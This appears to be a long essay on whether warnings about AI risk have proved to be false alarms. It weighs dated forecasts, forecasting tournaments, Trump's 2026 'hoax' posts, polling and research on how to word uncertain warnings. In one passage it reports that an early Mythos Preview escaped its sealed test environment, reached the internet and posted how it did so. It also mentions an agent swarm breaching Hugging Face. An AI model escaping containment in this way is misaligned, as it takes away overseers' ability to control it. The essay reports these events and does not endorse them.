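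By contrast, pancake (2026), the developer of the code-analysis program radare2, writes in *Myths in R2Land* of receiving 372 reports and finding no false positives among them. The developer had already fixed everything an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in a single version of Firefox.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws has held up. Anthropic also gained publicity and may have wanted it, but a company's motive doesn't determine whether its claim is true. Nobody knows how much damage an unrestricted release in April would have done. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, called such announcements "a great way to build buzz" but thought the caution in this case was probably warranted.

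### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

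The laboratories did not pause but trained and released many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and humanity has survived. Some people conclude that the warnings failed. At a *New York Times* event in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were discounting such predictions because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Neither text contains a prediction with a date, and the letter's signers were asking for a precaution. The lack of a catastrophe since then is evidence mainly against the views of anyone who privately thought that the next model after GPT-4 would probably cause one.

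### Thresholds that were too low

Some advocates made a more concrete mistake. Because the amount of computing used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's danger, several groups proposed rules for models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations in a category that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers did not intend. It recommended outside audits and strict security, and wanted developers to withdraw models that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy".

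Meta had released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, that same summer. Anyone could download it, and it caused no disaster. The Future Society had misjudged where the danger might begin, but this was not a failed forecast, because nobody there had predicted that every model in the category would be catastrophic. Still, people who remember the mistake have some reason to ask how advocates chose their current thresholds.

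A critic claimed that the protest group StopAI once warned that any model above 10²³ operations could cause an extinction event, and later removed the warning from its website. Nobody has produced the original page. If the claim is accurate, the warning is one of the clearest false alarms in the debate, though it came from a small group.

### Hinton and Yudkowsky

Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which people who quote him usually leave out. Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016 and still has a shortage. His forecast was about how well machines would read scans, so the number of radiologists doesn't test it directly, but following his advice in 2016 was a mistake.

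Hinton's failed forecast was about jobs, and he made it before he began campaigning about AI risk. It is a good reason to doubt his estimates of how fast AI will replace people at work. The deadlines for his later forecasts have not passed. In 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a period that runs to 2043. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, so he thought survival was much more likely.

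Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has argued for two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has repeatedly declined to say when. His prediction therefore has no deadline that could pass and prove him wrong, which his critics reasonably find suspicious. But someone can have good reason to think a bridge will collapse under a heavy enough truck without knowing when the truck will come.

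Yudkowsky did give dates when he was younger. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI, given his mixed record. Among other examples, Garfinkel wrote that in the late 1990s, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and destroy humanity by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", and he expected his own small group to build it.

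The nanotechnology forecast by Yudkowsky, a leading voice on AI risk, comes closer than anything else here to a dated prediction of doom that failed, but it concerned a different technology. His 2001 forecast did concern AI, but at that time it was more a promise than a warning. Both are reasons to discount his confidence, especially about sudden technological leaps. Scoring his whole record would be fairer than listing his worst forecasts, but he has made few dated predictions that anyone could score.

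### AI 2027

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, in April 2025. In the story, AI systems automate AI research by early 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then wipes out humanity.

When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028 and some of his co-authors expected it to take longer, but many readers took the title as their best guess. By late 2025 he had moved his estimate to around 2030. When he and his co-authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that progress on what they could measure had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events predicted for December 2027 would happen in about the middle of 2029.

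The main deadline in AI 2027 has not passed, so nobody can yet say that the forecast failed. AI 2027 will probably prove too early in some respects, by its writers' own account, but it made predictions that outsiders could check, and the writers published the result when it went against them. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, critics will have a fair point about its timing, but not about its account of what happens once AI can do AI research.

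### Searching for failed predictions of doom

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who is worried about AI risk, looked for predictions that had clearly failed. She began with five accusations that advocates had cried wolf, made in a Substack post, two tweets, an opinion piece in *Forbes* and Roose's podcast. None of the accusers cited a specific prediction. Around the end of 2024, she then asked on Twitter whether anyone knew of a dated prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false.

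Nobody sent her an example that met this standard. The replies included The Future Society's threshold, the claim about StopAI, Yudkowsky and GPT-2. She concluded that advocates had made some strategic mistakes, such as asking for strict regulation of models that were too weak to need it, but that the movement as a whole had not cried wolf.

Her method was weak, as she acknowledged. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the question, and most of her followers already shared her views, so the people most likely to have kept a list of failures probably never saw it. The standard was also demanding and excluded vague alarm, which may shape public memory more than any dated forecast does. Her result is better evidence that accusers seldom give examples than that no examples exist.

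She also wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years, it will be fair to say that her own movement cried wolf.

A critic's collection is a useful check on an advocate's. The archive Boys Who Cried AI, which The Living Library credits to Patrick Grady, lists dated forecasts by prominent people and marks each as "closed" or "open". Grady disclaims any wish to ridicule the forecasters. This table sorts 34 of the archive's 37 forecasts by what the forecaster said would happen:

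| Kind of forecast | Closed | Open | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reach some ability or bring some benefit | 15 | 8 | Simon on chess; Musk on AI smarter than any person by 2025 |
| AI will replace workers or reshape the economy | 4 | 4 | Hinton on radiologists; Amodei on entry-level office jobs |
| AI will cause wider harm or take over | 1 | 2 | Vinge on the end of the human era; *AI 2027* |

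Some forecasts fit more than one row, since Musk and Good have also warned about the machines they predicted. But any reasonable sorting gives far more failed promises than failed warnings.

The one closed warning is by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In Grady's archive, this forecast closed in 2023. But Vinge gave more precise dates in the same essay, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast may well be wrong, but 2030 is still four years away.

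The archive also adds deadlines that the forecasters did not give. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future", which the archive turned into 2021. Its quotation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that jobs were "definitely going to go away" contains no date. The archive closed that entry for a better reason, because Altman retracted the prediction in May 2026, saying he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would eliminate by then.

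### Has AI progress been faster or slower than people predicted?

Both collections contain only forecasts that something would happen, so they leave out predictions that AI could not do something, or not for decades, that proved wrong within a few years. Anyone who read only these collections would conclude that forecasts of AI progress are always too optimistic.

Organized forecasts, by contrast, have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would do on several standard tests by June 2022. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved 50 percent. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected a score of 57 percent, and the actual score was 68. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems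 could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put the chance at 2.3 percent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

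In 2026 AI again improved faster than expected. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the hacking abilities of AI were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. Mythos Preview also scored 97.6 percent on the 2026 United States mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3 percent for Anthropic's previous model.

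These results are consistent with the archive because the forecasters were answering different questions. Famous individuals who predicted when human-level AI would arrive have mostly given dates that were too early, while panels asked about a particular test a few years ahead have mostly given dates that were too late. *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts of 2025, overestimated progress, but many professionals underestimated it by a wide margin. Anyone correcting for past errors therefore has to know which kind of forecast they are hearing.

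Forecasts of AI's social effects look less accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Altman said in May 2026 that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic impact. In 2012 the investor Vinod Khosla expected machines to replace 80 percent of what doctors do within a decade, but the number of doctors grew. AI's social effects also depend on companies, laws and habits, which change more slowly than AI test scores.

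### A skeptic changes his mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He was dismayed by how much of the talk was about AI, and wrote in Vox that he worried speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping the poor. In 2026 he wrote that it was now extremely obvious he had been wrong.

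Matthews blamed two of his own rules of thumb. He had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, governments, banks and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted any argument that depended on several imaginative steps. He now gives more weight to the people he dismissed. As an example, he cited the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. He wrote that these were very accurate, and that their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did.

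Matthews now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, so he has a professional reason to think well of this community. He is also one person, and nobody has counted how many skeptics or believers have changed their minds. But he explains specifically what he got wrong, and the forecasting results support him on the pace of progress.

He retracted only part of what he had said. He wrote that he was wrong to dismiss the idea that AI could become hugely important, but that he had not needed to accept anyone's particular estimate of the danger. The people he now trusts disagreed about the danger in 2015 and still do. He still doubts some of their forecasts, such as economic growth of 30 percent a year.

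Correctly predicting that AI would improve quickly is some evidence of good judgment, and it makes one premise of the warnings more credible, namely that very capable machines could arrive within the forecasters' lifetimes. Whether such machines would escape control is a separate question, and there are few outcomes to judge it by. In one case from Anthropic's own testing, described by The Decoder, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of its sealed environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Anthropic found that such behavior was rarer in the final version than in earlier models, but expected worse consequences when it did occur, because the model was more capable.

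## How politicians and commentators use failed predictions against AI warnings

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, partly because of a cyberattack in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him, and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight. President Trump replied two days later in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network.

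### The posts of September 14

Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centers that he said pleased only China.

In an afternoon post, Trump wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centers are bad for a neighborhood are "the same people that said, just a short time ago," that climate change would end the world (Eastman, 2026, *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*). He did not say who had made the climate prediction or for what date, so nobody could check it. In his fifth post about AI that day, he called himself the "Hoax Buster".

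The post also merges two groups that have little in common. Amodei, Altman and Musk run companies that need data centers, while people who object to a data center near their homes are mostly worried about their own neighborhood. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that a majority of Americans oppose building data centers near them, which is too large a group for everyone in it to have predicted the end of the world.

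Trump did not deny every danger from AI. He took credit that day for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and his government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The two positions are compatible if he thinks a company can misuse AI but AI cannot escape control. However, the climate comparison doesn't support that distinction, since it would count equally against a warning about misuse.

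### "We'll all be dead in twelve years"

A week later, in a post on September 21, Trump claimed that the "same people that said, 'We'll all be dead in twelve years'" were now saying AI "is going to kill us". He repeated the line the next day at the UN General Assembly, where he said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

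He named nobody, but he almost certainly meant a remark by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York. In January 2019 she said the world would end "in 12 years if we don't address climate change", as quoted in CNN's *Fact-checking Trump, AOC climate claims* (2019).

The twelve-year figure came from a report the UN's climate panel published in October 2018. The panel found that the world could still hold warming to 1.5°C, especially if carbon dioxide emissions fell by 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around mid-century. Because 2030 was then twelve years away, journalists turned this into twelve years to save the planet, and Ocasio-Cortez into twelve years until the end of the world.

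Climate scientists objected immediately. Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019) quotes Kate Marvel of NASA, who said that "12 years isn't a deadline" and that the world would not end in exactly twelve years even if emissions continued as usual. Andrea Dutton of the University of Florida blamed the media for a "complete mischaracterization" of the report. Gavin Schmidt rejected all such framings because the damage rises steadily with emissions and nothing special happens on a particular date.

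The twelve-year claim went from report to slogan much as the cooling story did. But none of the scientists Axios quoted in 2019 defended the claim, so it does not seem to have been even a minority prediction within climate science.

The forecast also hasn't failed, since twelve years from January 2019 is January 2031, more than four years after Trump's post. It was also conditional, and in May 2019 Ocasio-Cortez disowned the literal reading, tweeting that anyone who took it literally had "the social intelligence of a sea sponge", as the Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported. Her answer is not entirely convincing. Many people who heard the original remark had no reason to think she was joking, and when Axios asked about it in January, her spokesman, Corbin Trent, had defended its substance and called the rest a quibble over "phraseology". A listener can fairly hold the exaggeration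 against her. CNN had observed at the time that her statement, like one of Trump's on the other side, gave opponents ammunition.

Trump also supported his case by claiming that "nobody was dead". Researchers disagree about how to count deaths from climate change, but the figure isn't zero, and Walker cites estimates in the millions. Trump also claimed that campaigners had renamed global warming "climate change" because the planet was cooling. NASA published a page titled "Nope, Earth Isn't Cooling" under Trump's own administration, and according to Walker, the month before Trump's post was the hottest on record. The two names are about equally old in this debate. Wallace Broecker used both "climatic change" and "global warming" in the title of his 1975 paper.

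This reverses the usual cooling story, since in Trump's version the cooling was real and the prediction of warming was the false alarm. People can make the argument with either version because it requires only that the experts were wrong about something.

### Who are "the same people"?

None of the reports on Trump's posts connects Amodei, Altman or Musk to Ocasio-Cortez's twelve-year claim. Some campaigners probably worry about both climate and AI, but the warnings Trump was answering came from people who build AI and were describing their own products. Any record they have on climate forecasts is nearly irrelevant to those warnings.

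Trump could have cited their record on AI, which is relevant, including the fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Instead he chose a field where his supporters already believed the experts were wrong. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he also listed the AI warnings alongside the Russia investigation and his impeachments, neither of which involved a scientific forecast. A listener who accepts that list connects the items by the kind of person making the accusation, so no particular prediction has to fail for that listener to dismiss the AI warnings.

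Amodei's essay contains a warning that critics may cite later. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more "without the necessary guardrails". That period ends in September 2027. If the internet is still working then, somebody will probably write that Anthropic's chief executive predicted its collapse within a year. That version would omit the condition about guardrails and turn a warning about what agents might be able to do into a prediction of what they would do.

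### Accusations without a forecast

Most of the people who dismissed the warnings in September 2026 did not cite a failed prediction. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during an on-stage interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had described the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological warfare) connected to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

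| Speaker | Charge against the warnings | Earlier forecast cited |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 14 (morning) | AI takeover is a hoax | None |
| Trump, September 14 (afternoon) | The same people warned about climate change | Undated, with no speaker named |
| Trump, September 21 and 22 | The same people expected everyone to be dead in twelve years | Probably Ocasio-Cortez, 2019 |
| Huang | Too much alarmism | None |
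| Sacks | A funded campaign with a political purpose | None |
| Eastman | "Scare tactics" like those used about the climate | None |
| Marcus | "Scare, hype, release" | GPT-2 in 2019 and Mythos in 2026 |

Leslie Eastman, who writes for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, went furthest in treating the comparison as obvious. She presented Trump's post as a blow against reporters' scare tactics and took it for granted that climate change was a hoax. Her own post gives readers who disagree about the climate no reason to doubt the warnings about AI.

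Sacks's charge is different because it concerns motives, which can be bad whatever a person's record. An answer to it should address money and influence. Companies that already lead a market can benefit from rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals, which is what Sacks means by regulatory capture. But Trump undercut this explanation when he asked in a September 14 post when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders have no selfish reason to ask for them, and their warnings become more credible.

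Huang, the head of Nvidia, had a motive too. Stocks slipped that Monday because a slower buildout would mean less demand for chips and construction materials, so he had a great deal to lose if people believed the warnings. But Nvidia's and Anthropic's interests don't prove either Huang or Amodei wrong.

### Critics who make a different argument

Some of the best-known critics of AI warnings don't rely on past false alarms, or use them for another purpose. Gary Marcus, who is worried about AI himself, objects that companies oversell what their systems can do and that this will make people less credible when they warn of a real danger. He is predicting the false-alarm effect, and the weather research applies more directly to his argument than to Trump's version, since the same few companies keep making the claims.

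AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that studies the effects of automated decisions, argues that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. A firm that describes its product as powerful enough to end humanity is also advertising it, and drawing attention away from current harms such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. This criticism would be reasonable even if no AI forecast had ever failed. But a warning can be useful to a company and also true, as with Anthropic's claims about the security flaws that Mythos found. Talk of danger also didn't obviously help the industry in September 2026, when it was followed by falling share prices and an argument with the president.

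In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a full alternative to warnings about AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They argue that after a method is invented, building products with it and getting people to use them is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations and laws have to change. They therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they favor policies that help it withstand many kinds of accidents over policies that restrict who may have powerful AI.

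This claim about how technology spreads can be tested against evidence. The forecasting record partly supports it, since predictions about AI's effects on jobs have been much too early even when predictions about its abilities were too cautious. The July attack is harder to reconcile with it, because a group of agents can do damage as soon as someone runs them, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary computer security is the right defense against that too. Either way, the disagreement is about AI, and settling the disputes over *Newsweek* in 1975 would not help resolve it.

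### What the public thinks

Polls show little sign that the "hoax" argument is persuading most Americans. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC survey published on October 8, about three weeks after Trump's first posts, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

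The parties' agreement on AI contrasts with climate change, where Republicans make nearly all the contrarian claims in Congress. Trump's posts invited his supporters to see AI warnings in the same partisan way. Most of them did not seem to have done so in early October, but climate skeptics took years to spread that habit of thought, so it might not show up in three weeks.

These polls can't measure the effect of the argument. People might have been more concerned without it. The questions also differ, and somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or children's homework. Concern was also high long before the posts. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in June 2025. Most of that rise came in the months after OpenAI released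 ChatGPT, so people's first experience of a capable chatbot is a more likely cause than anything politicians said. By September 2026, several hacks by AI agents and a public dispute between the president and the companies' leaders could also have affected opinion.

A better test would ask the same people the same question before and after September 14, and compare Republicans who saw the posts with Republicans who did not. A randomized experiment with the twelve-years post would be better still. Neither study seems to exist. There also seems to be no count of how often people use failed predictions against AI warnings in news or on social media, like the one Coan and colleagues made for climate. This section therefore relies on prominent examples, which can't show how common the argument is.

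### Trump's change of tone

Trump changed his tone within weeks. On September 29 he said that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In November he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", and expressed openness to working with Democrats on them, as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg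 reported.

The old climate forecasts were the same in November as in September, but AI had become a political liability, and the congressional elections took place in early November. Public worry may therefore have influenced the president more than his posts influenced the public, though this is a guess based on the order of events. The companies were also lobbying him, and a president can accept an accord that has no downside for him without changing his mind.

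The argument may matter more as a justification. Trump had opposed AI regulation long before he compared it to climate policy. He revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and issued his own fuller order only in June 2026. He therefore did not reach his position by examining failed predictions, and correcting the twelve-years story would probably not have changed it. The comparison could still influence officials and members of Congress who have not yet decided, by giving them a familiar reason to delay. Their votes would be better evidence of its influence than the polls.

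## How to word a warning so that it can be checked

People who issue warnings can't stop opponents from quoting them misleadingly, but they can make it harder. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's remark about the end of the world was easy to misuse because its only condition came last, where anyone could cut it off. A warning that names an event, a date and a probability is harder to distort and easier to check. Scientists often hesitate to state their uncertainty because they expect the public to mistake it for incompetence. Experiments suggest this fear is exaggerated, although some ways of admitting uncertainty do lower trust.

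### Ranges, caveats and vague words

*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes a study in which Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and their colleagues showed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a scientific statement about sea-level rise over the next hundred years. One group read only the most likely figure, about 4 feet. A second group also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read the most likely figure, the worst case and a best case of 1 foot. High trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points more common among people who read the full range than among those who read the single figure. Adding only the worst case did not raise trust.

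Half of the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways", and high trust fell to 4.9 points below the level for the single figure. The results were similar across education levels and political parties. People evidently accepted uncertainty with a number at each end, but lost confidence when scientists said nobody could measure the consequences. Many AI warnings give only a worst case or describe consequences that nobody can measure, the two forms that did not help.

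*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment, migration and past global warming. Some read only a number, while others also read a range or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The sentence lowered trust in the number by about half a standard deviation, and the range by about a seventh of one. Trust in the people who produced the number fell slightly with the sentence and hardly at all with the range.

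Van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated an article about unemployment. Neither a range nor the word "estimated" significantly changed their trust. In the online experiments, readers did not notice that "estimated" or "around" implied uncertainty. They may also miss the caution in a warning that says something "could" happen.

These were statistics about the present and the past, and people may judge forecasts differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study of predicted COVID-19 deaths in which people who saw a range expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Numerical ranges are safer than vague words, but they can sometimes reduce trust. It is also unclear how people would react to a range as wide as AI experts' estimates of the chance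 of extinction, which run from almost zero to more than one in four.

### After a forecast goes wrong

Probabilities also reduce the damage from a wrong forecast, according to experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who published some of them in 2012. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) describes a longer version of the road-salting task, with 304 students and 120 nights. Leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000 instead of $5,000. The forecast temperature was wrong by about 3°F on average for half of the nights and by about 6.5°F for the other half.

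The table covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Trust is on a five-point scale, and losses are the average amount per night by which students' decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

| What the forecast contained | Trust | Loss with smaller errors | Loss with larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 2.14 | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice on salting | 2.21 | $127 | $459 |
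| Temperature and percent chance of freezing | 2.58 | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and number of nights in 100 that freeze | 2.82 | $89 | $320 |

Everyone did worse when the forecast errors grew, but students who knew the odds lost less and trusted the forecasts more. If a forecaster has given a 20 percent chance of frost, a mild night doesn't look like a mistake. In three such experiments, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) found that people who received advice instead of the odds did no better than people who received only a temperature (*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*).

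The 134 students who saw the less accurate forecasts first did about equally badly with or without probabilities, and their losses stayed high after the forecasts improved. If this carries over to the public, a scientist who switches to careful probabilities after years of overconfident claims may gain little at first. It may not carry over, because the students got feedback 120 times, each within seconds, while an AI forecaster may wait decades for a single result.

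### Showing readers the whole field

A warning that shows how opinion in a field is spread keeps readers from mistaking one person's forecast for the field's view. For AI, the best-known figures come from a series of surveys that began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2022. Their median estimate of the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 percent. The mean was 16 percent because a minority gave much higher numbers.

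Readers learn more from the spread than from the median. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 percent thought machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. These figures contradict both the claim that AI researchers expect doom and the claim that only a fringe worries about it.

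The wording of the questions affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked other randomly chosen respondents about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent, twice the median for extinction from AI in general. That is inconsistent, because the first is only one of the ways the second could happen and so can't be more likely. Wording also affected the timing estimates. Researchers who named the year by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years.

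Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear doom. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted replied, so worried ones might also have been overrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answered this second objection better than the first. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. That evidence doesn't show whether the wording of the question suggested a number. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower after they saw the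 odds of other rare events.

A different team's survey from 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median of only 2 percent for an outcome as bad as extinction. Two surveys from 2026 define the disaster more precisely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts, because public arguments about AI seldom produce forecasts that could prove false. The panel's survey of May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defined a catastrophe as one in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years.

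| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | 40–60% |

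The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organizers adapted a question from the 2023 survey, and the audience's median was about ten times the researchers'. People who choose to attend an event on extinction from AI are probably already worried about it, so anyone who cites "a survey" in a warning should also say who answered it.

The other new survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The other panel's estimate for 2030 was much lower, at 1 percent even with rapid progress, but it was for the death of a tenth of humanity, whereas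 Saeri and colleagues also count a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

The International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 governments, summarizes research and does not poll its contributors. The first edition, in January 2025, described some experts as thinking that losing control of AI was implausible, some as thinking it likely, and some as thinking it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. It did not give the share of experts who held each view. The second edition, in February 2026, also reviewed evidence instead of counting opinions. The report is a good source for the reasons behind each view, but surveys, despite their flaws, are needed to show how common each view is.

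### Press releases

Exaggeration often starts in the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. About a third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage.

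That study could not show that the releases caused the exaggeration, since some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), with 312 releases from nine press offices. They proposed wording that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases and an explicit caveat about cause and effect for others. Press officers did not always adopt the changes, so proposing them had only a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence 56 percent of the time when the new wording was proposed and 52 percent when it was not. When the releases were compared as issued, the figures were 60 and 32 percent, but that comparison was not randomized. Journalists were no less likely to cover the cautious releases.

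The University of Queensland's press release (2026) on Saeri and colleagues' survey put the condition first, saying that the figure of 18 risks applied if nobody acted to reduce risk over the next five years. It said the number fell to 5 with pragmatic precautions, and it defined catastrophic outcomes. IDM's headline, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, omits both the probability and the condition, although the article gives the definition in its first paragraph. If the 2030s begin without a catastrophe, critics will find the headline easier to quote than the release.

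### Owning errors

Scientists may avoid checkable forecasts because they fear being publicly wrong. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, 2016) asked 4,786 American adults to judge scientists in imaginary situations, such as one in which another laboratory failed to reproduce a scientist's result. People's opinions of the scientist depended more on how the scientist responded to the new evidence than on whether the original result was true.

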